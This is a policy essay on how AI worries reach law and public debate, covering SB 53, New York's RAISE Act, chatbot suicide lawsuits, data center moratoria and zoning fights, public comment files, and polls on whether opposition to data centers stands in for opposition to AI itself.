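Legislators can act without a plaintiff, and California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, deals with catastrophic risk directly. The law defines such a risk as a foreseeable risk that an advanced model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve one of a few listed dangers, such as help with building a biological weapon or a model evading the control of its developer or user.

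Large developers must publish a plan for managing such risks and follow it. They must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law protects employees who raise concerns, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law describes loss of control in nearly the same words used by people who fear it.

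The law is a modest response to the fear. It lets officials punish a developer for breaking its own published plan, but gives nobody the power to stop a model's release. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed a stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to build in a way to shut their models down.

New York's RAISE Act followed a similar course. The version legislators passed in June 2025 would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that dropped this ban. The amendments also brought the act close to California's law, though with a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents. It was due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

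On paper, charity law produced the stronger restraint. OpenAI has a committee that can halt a release for safety reasons, while SB 53 mainly requires developers to produce documents and report accidents. But the charity-law conditions bind only OpenAI, because its founders set it up as a charity in 2015. Google and Meta never put their AI work under a charity, so no attorney general could have asked the same of them. SB 53 covers every large developer and will still apply if one changes its corporate form.

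### When the legal ground matches the harm

Families suing over chatbots and suicide have had to do little to recast their concerns as legal claims. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of talking to chatbots on Character.AI, a service that lets users converse with invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google for wrongful death, negligence and defective design. Her complaint was about the harm she had suffered, and she had standing to sue because her son had already died.

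Garcia's case was not easy, even though its legal ground matched her concern. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' words as speech. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at that early stage and let most of the claims go ahead. Garcia and several other families agreed to settle with the companies in January 2026 on undisclosed terms, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused her son's death.

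In August 2025, Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT at length. They asked for damages and also for age checks, parental controls and an automatic end to conversations about self-harm. OpenAI replied that Adam had broken its terms of use and that ChatGPT had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

These cases serve as a rough control for the others. If people get the wrong remedy because they had to borrow a legal ground, families whose legal claims matched their concerns should get something closer to what they wanted. To some extent they did. OpenAI introduced parental controls about a month after the Raines sued, and Character.AI stopped open-ended chats for under-18s that November. But the writers who settled with Anthropic got money and no limit on the AI model that competes with them. The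 comparison is imperfect because legislators, attorneys general and reporters were also pressing the chatbot companies at the time, and adding parental controls is a much smaller concession than giving up a product.

Even here, the lawsuit did not cover everything the parents wanted. A court can compensate a family for its loss, but it has no general power to regulate chatbots. In September 2025, Garcia and Matthew Raine testified before a Senate subcommittee and asked for rules to protect other people's children.

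The Raines learned what ChatGPT had said to their son by reading the conversations on his phone after he died. Parents who cannot unlock their child's phone may have no reason to blame a chatbot, so their cases would not appear in court records.

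## What people say at planning hearings and in comment files

Most people who worry about AI will never sue over it. If they tell an official at all, it will probably be at a public meeting or in a comment to an agency, where they don't need a lawyer, standing or a cause of action. A resident can usually tell her planning board that AI will ruin her daughter's career without being cut off, but the board would struggle to defend rejecting an application for that reason.

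Hearings and comment files are better places than court dockets to find people's worries in their original form. The hearings total thousands of hours and the files contain tens of thousands of letters, so researchers have started using language models to sort the material.

### What a planning board may consider

American local governments have only the powers over land that their states give them, for purposes such as public health, safety and orderly land use. How freely a board can refuse a data center depends on the zoning of the site. If the zoning code permits data centers there "by right", the board checks the plan against fixed standards, such as height and distance from the road, and normally has to approve a plan that complies. If the code requires a special permit, the board holds a hearing and applies criteria that usually include noise, traffic and fit with neighbouring uses.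 If the owner needs the land rezoned, elected officials decide, and courts give them more latitude.

Many counties no longer allow data centers by right. Tech Policy Press' *The State of Data Center Policy in the United States* lists several in Virginia, including Loudoun and Fairfax, that now require special permits, with site assessments, noise studies and public hearings. Residents there can now raise concerns at a hearing, and the permit rules set out which subjects count.

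If a board refused a special permit because the data center would run AI programs that put accountants in other states out of work, the developer would have several good arguments in court. The permit criteria don't mention jobs in other states. The harm comes from what the computers do, and a board would be unlikely to refuse an office building because its tenant designed labour-saving software. Refusing the permit wouldn't save any accountant's job, since the same programs could run in the next county. Courts in many states also don't let towns use zoning mainly to protect existing businesses from competition, which is close to what this board would be doing.

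This is an inference from general zoning law, because courts do not seem to have ruled on exactly this kind of refusal. A town council that declined to rezone farmland would have a stronger legal position, particularly if it also cited traffic.

Similar limits apply to a moratorium, a temporary halt on permits. Columbia Law School's *Local Moratoria Against Data Center Construction* advises towns to tie the pause to studying land use or rewriting the rules, to set an end date (state law often allows a year at most), and to give a valid public purpose, such as health, the environment or infrastructure. The list of purposes is open-ended, but a town that cited job losses would have to explain how a year of studying local land use would help it understand them.

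Developers have begun to treat general hostility to data centers as a weak legal basis for restricting them. In Imperial County, California, a developer is challenging an emergency moratorium that required a "current and immediate threat" to public health, safety or welfare. According to WilmerHale's *Using Temporary Pauses to Develop Permanent Regulation* (2026), the company argues that community opposition alone cannot be such a threat.

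Monroe Township in New Jersey banned data centers in April 2026, then refused Hexa Builders' application to build a million-square-foot data center. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A South Jersey town banned data centers* (2026) reports that Hexa sued for $300 million, alleging violations of equal protection and free speech, and that the case has moved to federal court. *Data Centre Developer Sues New Jersey Town for $300m* (Oladimeji, 2026) describes Hexa's claim that the township rejected the proposal because it opposed data centers, not because the proposal was flawed. If the courts accept that kind of argument, residents who tell the board they hate AI could help the developer, much as residents who mentioned radiation could weaken their own case against a cell tower.

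Residents of Saline Township, Michigan, mostly raised the usual objections to noise, the depletion of their wells and possible electricity shortages, according to The Saline Post's *Related Digital, Landowners Sue Saline Township for Rezoning Denial*. The board voted 4 to 1 against rezoning. The developer and the landowners then sued, arguing that the township was illegally excluding a whole type of land use.

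### A year of moratoria

A town that doubts it could defend rejecting a data center can temporarily stop taking applications. In December 2025, one tracker counted 28 local moratoria and lesser restrictions on data centers nationwide. A year later it counted nearly 600, according to Lansing's *Can California Pass A Data Center Moratorium?* (2026). Other counts are much lower. McGuireWoods' *State and Federal Legislative Wave Reshaping Data Center Industry* (2026) put the number of local governments with outright bans or restrictions at more than 100 in August, when another tracker listed over 530 local laws. The counts evidently differ in what they include, but all of them show a steep rise.

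State governments have joined in, using whatever powers they have.

| Measure | What it does | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maine, LD 307 | Would have banned data centers over 20 megawatts until November 2027 | Governor Janet Mills vetoed it in April 2026 |
| New York, Executive Order 62 | Pauses state environmental permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more | Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 14 July 2026 |
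| New York, S10642/A11560 | Would pause certain permits for one year for data centers of 20 megawatts or more | Both houses passed it on 4 June 2026, but it was still on its way to Hochul on 2 December |
| Texas | Halts new grid connections for data centers until an audit by the grid operator | In effect in August 2026 |
| Oregon | The governor asked the environmental regulator to pause permits | Announced in autumn 2026 |

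Fifty megawatts is roughly the average demand of 40,000 American homes.

The Maine House voted 72 to 65 to override Governor Mills' veto, well short of the two-thirds it needed, according to Budion (2026) in *Despite initial support, Legislature fails to override Mills’ veto*. Mills still wanted work on the effects of large data centers to "commence without delay", according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. She also signed a law that bars data centers from the state's business development tax incentives.

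New York's order runs until a state department finishes a study of the industry's effects on the grid, water, air quality and host communities. Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026) notes that Hochul has spoken of about a year, though the order sets no deadline. The study's list of topics does not include AI's effects on work. But the order does distinguish between uses, exempting data centers that mainly serve purposes such as manufacturing, medical care and education. A megawatt used for hospital records strains the grid as much as a megawatt used for a chatbot, so the exemption could mean either that the state thinks some uses are worth the strain or that the strain was never its only concern.

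The wider New York bill passed the Senate 44 to 16 and the Assembly 102 to 39, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium* (2026). On 2 December, Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that many upstate residents and environmental advocates wanted Hochul to sign it.

Local officials have less freedom than governors, as officials in two Texas counties found. Hood County commissioners rejected a proposed moratorium after a state senator wrote that the county had no authority to impose one and threatened legal action, according to *From National Conference of State Legislatures* (2026). Hill County imposed a moratorium and then faced a $100 million federal lawsuit, based on the claim that the county had in effect taken property without paying for it. In June 2026 the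 county replaced the moratorium with a new approval procedure, according to K&L Gates' *Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (2026).

A town's earlier decisions can also limit its options. WYSO's *Urbana backed down from rules paving way for big data centers* (2026) describes an example in Ohio. In April 2025 the council made data processing a permitted use on manufacturing land, then annexed a developer's property and zoned it for manufacturing. In November it approved a tax abatement for the project. In February 2026 the zoning board rejected the developer's site plan, in March the council passed a 12-month moratorium, and by June the developer had sued. In Chatham County, North Carolina, a developer says it spent more than $11 million relying on a county permit that described its project as permitted by right.

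States can also strengthen local control. Pennsylvania now requires a local government's consent before the state issues its own permits. The federal government wants data centers built faster and has asked Congress to override state AI laws. The Regulatory Review's *Jockeying for Control of AI Data Centers* suggests the proposal arguably would not override state data center laws.

In Monterey Park, California, 88 per cent of voters approved a permanent ban on data centers. They didn't have to give reasons or persuade a judge, so a vote prompted by noise counted the same as one prompted by fear of losing a job. Referendums are therefore the easiest way to act on a worry the law doesn't recognise, but their results are among the least informative for anyone studying that worry.

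### A pause to let democracy catch up

Members of Congress aren't bound by zoning criteria, and some say plainly that they want to stop data centers because of AI. Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York introduced a bill to freeze new construction until Congress passes a comprehensive AI law. According to C3 News Mag's *Blocking Data Centers Won’t Make Electricity Cheaper*, that law would have to address the technology's potential effects on jobs, electricity prices and the environment. Sanders has also said that a pause would "give democracy a chance to catch up", a remark that *The Infrastructure Divide* (Koyama, Chen and Saxena, 2026) found in Reddit posts.

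In this bill, Sanders uses data centers as leverage to get rules for AI, since the buildings are the part of AI that a government can most easily delay. He can be open about this strategic choice because a senator can cite lost work and democratic control as reasons, which a planning board can't safely do. His argument shows that some opponents care about more than water, but not how many people at a township meeting agree with him. He also lists electricity prices and the environment among his concerns.

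### What speakers said in 1,707 meetings

Researchers study what people talk about at local meetings using content analysis, which means sorting texts into categories and counting them. The counts can show how often a subject comes up, who raises it and whether that changes over time, but not why someone raised it. They also leave out any subject that has no category.

*Local community opposition to data centers is clear and growing* (Rauh, Reece and Simko, 2026) draws on nearly 150,000 transcripts of local government meetings held in 48 states between 2007 and 2026. Data centers came up in 1,707 of the meetings. The share of meetings that discussed them rose from under 1 per cent in early 2023 to nearly 10 per cent since March 2026. Talk of casinos and drug treatment clinics, which neighbours also tend to resist, stayed about level. We can't infer much about motives from the rise, though,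 because developers were also proposing far more data centers.

The researchers divided the relevant parts of the meetings into about 10,000 blocks of ten sentences. They coded 128 blocks by hand and gave them to a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, as examples for coding the rest. The model agreed with the human coders on 97 per cent of the sample blocks about noise, but only 75 per cent of those about infrastructure.

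Land use came up most often. Along with infrastructure, electricity, water and other utilities, it appeared in about 25 to 40 per cent of the discussions. Economic subjects, mostly jobs and taxes, appeared in about 20 to 30 per cent, and noise and traffic in 10 to 15 per cent. Speakers were most favourable when they talked about economic development and most critical when they talked about air quality.

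Officials spoke far more favourably about data centers than residents did. In meetings where only officials discussed them, favourable remarks outnumbered critical ones by nearly 25 percentage points. Where members of the public did more than three-quarters of the talking, critical remarks led by about 60 points. Some of this gap probably reflects who turns up, because residents with no objection to a data center have little reason to attend. The model also mislabelled speakers fairly often. Its labels matched those of the human coders 74 per cent of the time for officials and 81 per cent for the public. Random labelling errors would normally make the gap look smaller than it is.

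Rauh and colleagues say the main tension in these meetings is between economic development and local costs. But none of the fifteen subjects in their coding instructions covers AI's effects on the wider world. "Safety" covers hazardous materials, fire and emergency services. The economic development category covers jobs, hiring and pay. If one speaker says a data center will bring thirty jobs to the county and another says it will help eliminate thirty thousand, the model might well put both remarks under economic development. If a third speaker says nobody will be able to control AI, the model may not count the remark under any subject.

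So the study doesn't show how often people raised AI itself. This matters for the proxy thesis because the researchers would have found people talking about land, power and water if those were people's real concerns, but also if the study had looked only for those topics.

The gap would be fairly easy to fill. A planning board's criteria restrict only its decision, so residents' remarks about AI should still be in the transcripts even when the board's reasons omit them. A researcher could search the same 10,000 blocks for remarks about AI taking jobs or escaping control. Comparing those remarks with the boards' written decisions would show how much the boards left out, and comparing early meetings with later ones might show whether residents learn not to mention AI.

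### Reddit, where no board is listening

If people talk about water at hearings only because a board can act on it, they should talk about other things online. Koyama and colleagues collected 798 Reddit posts about data centers and 102,328 comments on them, mostly from 2025 and January 2026. About 31 per cent of the posts opposed data centers, 12 per cent favoured them and the rest took no position. The opposing posts received 43,946 comments and the favourable ones 5,154.

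The opposing posts fell into four groups. About 43 per cent were about scarce resources, mainly water and electricity, and 34 per cent were about secretive approvals and local resistance. Another 13 per cent expressed political opposition, mostly calls for a pause, including Sanders's, and 8 per cent were about who profits and who pays. At first glance, this is evidence against the proxy thesis, because Reddit has no zoning criteria and people there still complained mostly about power, water and secrecy.

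The method may have contributed to that result. The researchers instructed DeepSeek v3.1, the language model that labelled the posts, to treat concern about water, electricity, money or health as opposition. They then grouped the model's short explanations of its labels instead of the posts themselves. These explanations seem likely to mention water and electricity because the instructions did. The researchers also searched for "data center" and similar terms, so they would have missed people who were angry about AI but never mentioned data centers.

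Only seven posts mentioned Sanders by name, but they drew nearly 60,000 votes and comments in total, more than the posts containing any other phrase. Some readers may have responded to his argument about democracy, and others just to his fame as a senator.

A program that sorts comments can miss a worry about AI. In one comment, mostly about renewable energy, the writer complains that "we can't opt out of AI" when searching or shopping online, or even at work. The study lists the comment as an example of the phrase "years ago", which the researchers connected with climate change, so this complaint about control was sorted under the environment.

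### Ten thousand letters about copyright

The US Copyright Office asked the public about AI in August 2023 and received 10,371 comments. Its notice raised four broad issues: training on copyrighted works, copyright in AI-generated material, outputs that infringe, and who is liable for them. People also wrote about losing work, which was not one of the four issues.

*Why artists are pushing for U.S. copyright reforms* (O'Brien, 2023) quotes several comments sent to the U.S. Copyright Office. A podcaster who feared that AI would replicate his voice wrote, "Please regulate AI. I'm scared." The actor and filmmaker Justine Bateman warned that AI could destroy the structure of the film business and replace much of its workforce. In the same letter, she called AI training perhaps "the largest copyright violation in the history of the United States" and asked the Office to stop "this practice of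 thievery". The television writer Lilla Zuckerman called AI a "plagiarism machine" and accused companies of wanting "to take human talent out of entertainment".

These writers were open about their fear of losing work. They put it next to the copyright complaint, often in the same paragraph, as though one followed from the other. They may sincerely hold both worries, or they may have come to see the threat to their livelihood as theft, and other explanations are possible. The letters make it hard to believe that these particular people were using copyright to hide a fear of losing work. But a reporter chose the quotations, and famous or vivid writers are more likely to be quoted than typical ones.

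An agency can sometimes respond to a worry outside its usual area, as the podcaster's case shows. Copyright does not protect the sound of a person's voice, but in July 2024 the US Copyright Office recommended a new federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of people's voices and appearances.

In *Using AI to Analyze the Sentiment of Public Comments*, Gupta and Ilin used a language model to analyse the whole file. They classed the 583 comments that came with an attached document as "expert" and the other 9,788 as from the "general public". A novelist who typed three sentences into the government's web form therefore counted as the general public, but she might have counted as an expert if she had attached them as a document.

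Gupta and Ilin found that 91.1 per cent of the general comments were negative about AI, compared with 51.8 per cent of the expert ones. They called the expert comments "more meaningful" and sorted only those by subject. For about 94 per cent of the people who wrote in, they recorded whether the comment was positive, neutral or negative, but not what the person was worried about. One of their sample comments from the public reads, in full, "AI is a threat to humanity." The commenter was telling the Copyright Office about a fear of catastrophe, but Gupta and Ilin counted the comment only as negative about AI.

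The subject counts for the experts follow the Office's questions, so they can't show worries the Office never asked about. Of the 583, 369 discussed whether AI-assisted work deserves copyright, 242 fair use in training, 210 liability and 107 infringing outputs. Experts may have discussed copyright in AI-assisted work most often because that question was easy to answer, rather than because they cared most about it.

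Gupta and Ilin also read too much into the numbers on fair use. Of the 242 comments, 39 per cent argued that fair use should not cover training, and from this they infer widespread support for applying fair use to training. But many of the other 61 per cent may be neutral, and they don't say how many were. They do give the split on copyright in AI-assisted work, where about 37 per cent were against it, 21 per cent were in favour and the rest were neutral.

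### An open question from the White House

In February 2025, the White House asked for advice on a national AI Action Plan. The request was much broader than the Copyright Office's. Its suggested topics included the workforce and intellectual property, so a person who feared for her job could say so directly. By April, the government had published 10,068 responses.

According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, nearly all of the more than 9,000 individuals who responded raised copyright. IAPP's article gives no figures for this claim because it analyses only the 755 comments from organisations. If the claim is right, it counts against the idea that people talk about copyright only when they are asked about it in a copyright venue. But the lawsuits had been in the news for two years by 2025, so people may have learned to see AI as a copyright problem, and many may have copied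 a campaign's wording.

*The People Have Spoken* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) includes individuals' comments in its full set. A language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, assigned each comment in that set up to two of six "worldviews", ranging from "Accelerationist", for people who want fast development and few rules, to "Safety Advocate", for people who worry about catastrophic risks. The researchers also read 45 responses closely, all from companies, industry associations, universities and advocacy groups, and none from individuals or labour unions.

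None of the six definitions mentions jobs. The model's instructions were to label a comment "Public Interest AI" if it stressed fairness for creators, and they listed "consent" and "opt-out" among the typical phrases. One of the paper's leading examples of the same worldview is the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which took OpenAI's side on fair use, so an illustrator who wants AI training stopped could get the same label as an organization that opposes her.

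The study also groups individuals with organizations. Its "Civil Society" category of 9,318 comments includes those from private citizens and non-profits, but also from trade associations, JPMorgan Chase and PepsiCo. The 16 comments from large technology companies have a separate category.

The model set aside another 485 comments as unserious, off-topic or too vague. One commenter wrote that AI "has no place in the future of America" and called it a scam. Carvão and colleagues explain that they did not object to such views but wanted only comments with constructive policy input. That's a reasonable rule for a study of policy proposals, but it means that someone opposed to AI altogether had to propose something to count as part of public opinion on AI.

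The most relevant comments were 463 from the Civil Society group for which the model failed to find a valid second worldview. According to the paper, these writers mostly described AI as the theft of creative work. Many also feared job loss, the devaluing of creative work, environmental damage and risks to national security, and some wanted development to stop. Carvão and colleagues don't report how many mentioned jobs. Still, these comments are the clearest sign in either file that the same people complain about copying and worry about work, and the overlap is visible mainly because the classification failed.

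The plan published in July 2025 offered support for training workers but did not mention copyright. Individuals who had raised copyright to protect their work got no response on that issue, though the plan did address a version of their underlying worry. Many of them would probably not consider a training course an answer.

### Do public debates redirect what artists say?

Comment files at least contain the words people chose to send. Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein (2025) asked in *When Algorithms Meet Artists* whether the public debate about AI art reflects what artists think. They gathered 125 articles, podcasts, legal filings and other documents, split them into 1,736 passages and grouped these into 20 topics. For comparison, they used an earlier survey of 252 American artists.

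Mukherjee-Gandhi and Muellerklein turned the artists' survey answers into 1,259 short statements, such as "I agree that AI art models are a threat to art workers". A program converted every statement and passage into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar language ended up close together, and assigned each statement to the nearest topic. Two of the 20 topics received 95 per cent of the statements. All 252 statements about ownership went to a topic the researchers labelled "AI Art Authenticity and Human Creativity", rather than to any of the three topics about copyright and legal protection. They conclude that public debate turns artists' property claims into a philosophical discussion about whether AI art is real art.

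The method can't establish that a legal claim turned into something no court could hear, which would be routing in reverse. The program put 116 statements that AI is good for art, 69 that it isn't and 67 expressing uncertainty into the same topic. The researchers take this to mean that people don't distinguish between the artists' positions in public debate. But the program could just as well have failed to distinguish between sentences that differ by one or two words, since the researchers had built them from the same templates. In a further check, 84 per cent of 38 answers that artists had written in their own words fell in the same areas as the matching statements. That helps somewhat, but the sample is small.

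The survey's ownership questions asked who should own a picture that an AI has made, while most of the lawsuits are about whether a company may train on the artist's pictures. An artist could answer the survey question without mentioning training, which also helps explain why her answer was some distance from the copyright topics. One artist brought up training anyway, writing that the technology "is trained using copyrighted material" and that the companies "have no right to profit from it".

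## What surveys find beneath the stated objections

Since late 2025, pollsters have asked more than 20,000 Americans about data centers. Respondents don't have to persuade a planning board, so those who object to AI more than to its water use have little reason to hide it. That makes these polls the best available test of the proxy thesis for data centers. The results conflict, partly because the pollsters' methods measure different things.

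### The proxy thesis and its uses

Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026) argues that data centers are "the proxy for citizen feedback on AI itself" because they are its most visible part. It links the land-use disputes to fears about jobs and about a handful of companies holding too much power. Someone who dislikes what AI is doing to her workplace has no official to complain to, but her county board may well have a data center on its agenda. Miquel Vila, lead analyst at the monitoring project Data Center Watch, has noticed people opposing data centers even when none is planned near them. "What they oppose is AI," he told Bove (2026), in *Tech companies dealing with data center protests locally*. He thinks they see stopping the buildings as the way to stop the technology.

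Supporters of the thesis can also point out that more Americans oppose local data centers than local nuclear plants. Gallup's *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* reports that in a March 2026 survey, 71 per cent opposed a data center in their area and 53 per cent opposed a nuclear plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never passed 63 per cent since Gallup began asking in 2001. A data center can't melt down, so physical danger doesn't explain the gap. But a nuclear plant supplies electricity and employs hundreds of people for decades, while a data center uses electricity and employs rather few. People could prefer the plant for those reasons without having any opinion about AI.

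The mild version of the thesis is that dislike of AI adds to the opposition that noise, water and electricity bills would have caused anyway. The strong version is that opposition would barely fall even if a developer solved all the local problems. Few people would dispute the mild version, and writers on the subject often slide from it into the strong one.

The strong version of the proxy thesis suits anyone who wants to ignore local complaints. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called worries about water "fake", according to TechSpot's *Survey finds Americans worry about AI data centers*. The Washington Examiner opinion article *Panic! At the Data Center* blames "misinformation and social panic" for most of the hostility. Neither relies on the proxy thesis, but both could use it to dismiss complaints further. A developer who believes that a woman complaining about her well is really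 upset about chatbots may see no point in testing the well. That inference is wrong because her motives don't affect the water level.

Activists have embraced the same idea. The Week's *Will the data center backlash halt AI’s advance?* describes an argument by Astra Taylor and Saul Levin that a local fight over land use can double as opposition to "job-eating algorithms" and autonomous drone strikes. A company and its opponents may therefore agree that the dispute isn't about water, leaving a resident who is worried about water without support from either side.

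In *Data centers' neighbors weigh in on how to manage them*, Zhang and Siddiki report that northern Virginia residents who have lived with data centers for many years are also resisting new ones, and have specific wishes about how to regulate them. Somebody who only wanted to stop AI would have little interest in a better-regulated data center. The Washington Examiner article, by contrast, mentions the region's decades with data centers as a sign that the fears are overblown.

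### How many people object

In polls, opposition ranges from about a third of Americans to nearly three-quarters. Part of this spread is real change over time, but a surprising amount comes from differences in the answer choices.

The table below compares six surveys. Stephen Ansolabehere, a Harvard political scientist, designed the earliest, and its totals appear in Axios' *Electricity rates aren't top concern about data centers, poll shows* (2026). Two come from the University of Pennsylvania, in Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), and one from the University of Virginia, in UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026). Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, produced *Behind the Backlash* (2026), whose totals appear in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash*.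 The last column excludes respondents who didn't take a side.

| Survey | Date | Support a local data center | Oppose | Opposed, among those taking a side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harvard | November 2025 | 40% | 32% | 44% |
| Annenberg, spring | February–March 2026 | 21% | 49% | 70% |
| Gallup | March 2026 | 27% | 71% | 72% |
| Milltown Partners | May 2026 | 38% | 34% | 47% |
| University of Virginia | June 2026 | under 20% | 65% | over 76% |
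| Annenberg, summer | June–July 2026 | 14% | 61% | 81% |

Gallup and Annenberg polled within weeks of each other, and their results agree almost exactly among people who took a side. Their overall figures, 71 per cent for Gallup and 49 per cent for Annenberg, differ because Annenberg let people say that they neither supported nor opposed a data center, while Gallup offered four answers, from strongly favour to strongly oppose.

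Milltown's result is odder. Its survey was taken between Annenberg's two but found far less opposition than either. The firm questioned registered voters from online panels, with extra people from five states where developers are building, and it's hard to see why that would make so large a difference. The same voters were much keener on a national pause, which 49 per cent supported and 16 per cent opposed, perhaps because a pause sounds more moderate than opposition. A purely "not in my backyard" attitude would produce the reverse, with people accepting data centers in general but refusing one near home. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026) found that pattern in April, when fewer than four in ten voters supported building data centers nationally and fewer still wanted one in their own community.

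The wording of the question could matter a great deal for the proxy thesis. Gallup and the Virginia researchers told people that the data center would support AI. If those words alone made people more hostile, that would be good evidence that AI was part of their objection. Pollsters could test this by mentioning AI to only a random half of respondents. Comparing separate polls wouldn't isolate the effect of the wording, because even a question that leaves AI out may appear in a survey that is otherwise all about AI, as it did at Annenberg.

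### Asking people for their reasons

In April 2026, Gallup asked members of its web panel who opposed data centers to explain why in their own words. Half mentioned excessive use of resources, including 18 per cent who named water and 18 per cent who named energy. Another 16 per cent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned the quality of local life, such as traffic or a better use for the land, and a similar share mentioned costs, such as higher utility bills. Most of the remaining objections concerned AI, which came up much less often than water, energy or costs.

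The University of Virginia's survey of more than 3,200 adults had similar results. The words opponents used most often included "water", "resources" and "environment". Republicans and Democrats used largely the same words, though Democrats mentioned the environment more often. Supporters wrote about jobs, community and the future.

Word counts can combine different meanings of the same word. "Power" was one of the two words opponents used most. Most of them presumably meant electricity, but the count would also include anyone who meant the power of big companies. "Jobs", also on the opponents' list, could refer to the few jobs a data center brings to the county or the many that AI might take away.

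Taken at face value, these answers contradict the strong version of the proxy thesis, but people often misjudge why they hold an opinion. In 1977, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to choose the pair on the far right, and nobody gave its position as the reason. People who are asked why they oppose a data center may likewise give the reason that sounds most plausible, and for a year news coverage has offered them water and electricity use as reasons.

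Gallup's figures suggest that environmental worry doesn't explain all the opposition to data centers. Among people who worry about the quality of the environment, 78 per cent opposed a local data center, but so did 52 per cent of those who don't. The opponents in the second group must have had some other objection, though for many of them it could be traffic or cost.

People answer differently when given a list of possible reasons. In May 2026, Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026) asked 1,000 adults what they would consider if a company proposed a data center in their community. They could tick as many items as they liked, including two about bad things AI might do.

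| What people would think about | Share who ticked it |
| --- | --- |
| Paying more for energy or water | 58.8% |
| Pollution and other harm to the environment | 50.4% |
| AI or automation putting people out of work | 43.7% |
| AI making society worse | 36.5% |
| New local jobs | 27.1% |
| Extra local tax revenue | 26.7% |
| AI making society better | 13.6% |

Well over a third of people thus connect a data center with lost jobs when someone suggests the link. Similarly, when the Virginia researchers listed five factors, including AI development, and asked how much each had influenced people's judgment, nearly 80 per cent of both supporters and opponents said that all five had.

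Lists of reasons probably exaggerate concern about AI, because ticking another box is easy and a person who had never linked the proposed building to her job may do so on reading the item. Open questions understate it, because many people write down one or two reasons and stop. AI's real share in people's thinking probably lies between the two. Even on Verasight's list, prices and pollution ranked above AI.

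Pollsters can also make people choose between considerations, as the polling company Public First (2026) did for a technology policy think tank. People focused on resources and costs, and those inclined to oppose a data center cared most about resources. When asked what sort of data center they would choose to build, they gave most weight to its water use. This is good evidence that the concern about water is sincere, because people who used water only as a pretext would have no reason to prefer a data center that uses less of it. But these choices don't measure how much people mind AI, because choosing among data centers doesn't reveal whether someone would rather have none.

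Third Way's *What's in It for Me?* describes an online focus group of 100 swing voters who worried about bills, water and the environment but would accept data centers if their communities gained a lot and didn't bear the costs. The organisers thought the scepticism was rooted "more in distrust than ideology". Koyama and colleagues reviewed earlier surveys and similarly saw "conditional acceptance" where others had seen rejection. People who would accept a good deal if they believed in it don't seem to be trying to stop AI.

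### Predicting who objects

Researchers can look at what else opponents have in common instead of asking for their reasons, so the findings don't depend on how well people understand their own motives. If people who dislike AI oppose data centers far more often than people who like it, that dislike may contribute to their opposition whether or not they mention it.

Milltown Partners surveyed 6,872 voters. According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Survey Finds AI Skepticism Is Fueling Opposition to New Data Center Projects* (2026), attitudes to AI and large technology companies were a better indicator of opposition to new data centers than living near one. The firm concluded that broader concerns about AI, big technology companies and economic fairness were behind most of the opposition.

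Headlines reported that only 8 per cent of opponents knew of a data center near their home, but according to Bove's article, the share was about the same for everyone surveyed. People may also live near a data center without knowing it. The Pew Research Center has calculated that 38 per cent of Americans live within five miles of one. Other residents are fighting proposed data centers that have not been built yet. Pew found that two-thirds of planned data centers are in rural areas, while 87 per cent of existing ones are in urban areas.

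Distance is a weak alternative to AI as an explanation for opposition to data centers, because it doesn't capture concern about electricity bills. Noise fades within a mile or so, but a data center can raise bills for customers much farther away. In Milltown's survey, 67 per cent of voters pointed to rising energy bills and 59 per cent to the likelihood that companies would keep the gains from AI. Someone 50 miles away can oppose a data center because of her bill, but in this analysis she would appear to have no local reason to object. Bove notes that data centers have probably had a marginal effect on prices in most of the country, but people who are wrong about the cause of their higher bills still worry about them.

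Milltown also has a commercial interest in what the survey finds. It advertises the report as containing "the messages most likely to move public opinion", and a technology company is more likely to buy messages if it thinks its problem is its image rather than water. This interest doesn't make the survey wrong, and academics without one have reached a similar conclusion.

Researchers at the University of Virginia ran a randomized survey experiment comparing attitudes to data centers, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. The UVA National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) reports that people seemed to judge the other three on the facility's pros and cons, but to treat data centers as a stand-in for "the AI industry at large". Cole (2026), in *The Data Center Backlash is Not About Data Centers*, reports that people opposed data centers even more than nuclear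 plants, and attributes this opposition more to distrust of developers, big technology companies and the federal government than to how close the facility would be. Maura Austin, one of the researchers, said that "people are channeling that resistance into data centers" (quoted in Kutner, 2026, *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers*).

The researchers randomly assigned participants a facility to judge, which makes the comparison between facilities trustworthy. They couldn't randomly assign distrust of the government, so the evidence that distrust explains opposition is a correlation, as in Milltown's survey. Distrust of a developer is also different from dislike of AI. A resident who doubts a developer's promise about her well is worried about her water and whether the developer will keep its word. Cole also reports that people expect fewer local jobs and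 benefits from a data center than from a warehouse, which is an ordinary local reason to object.

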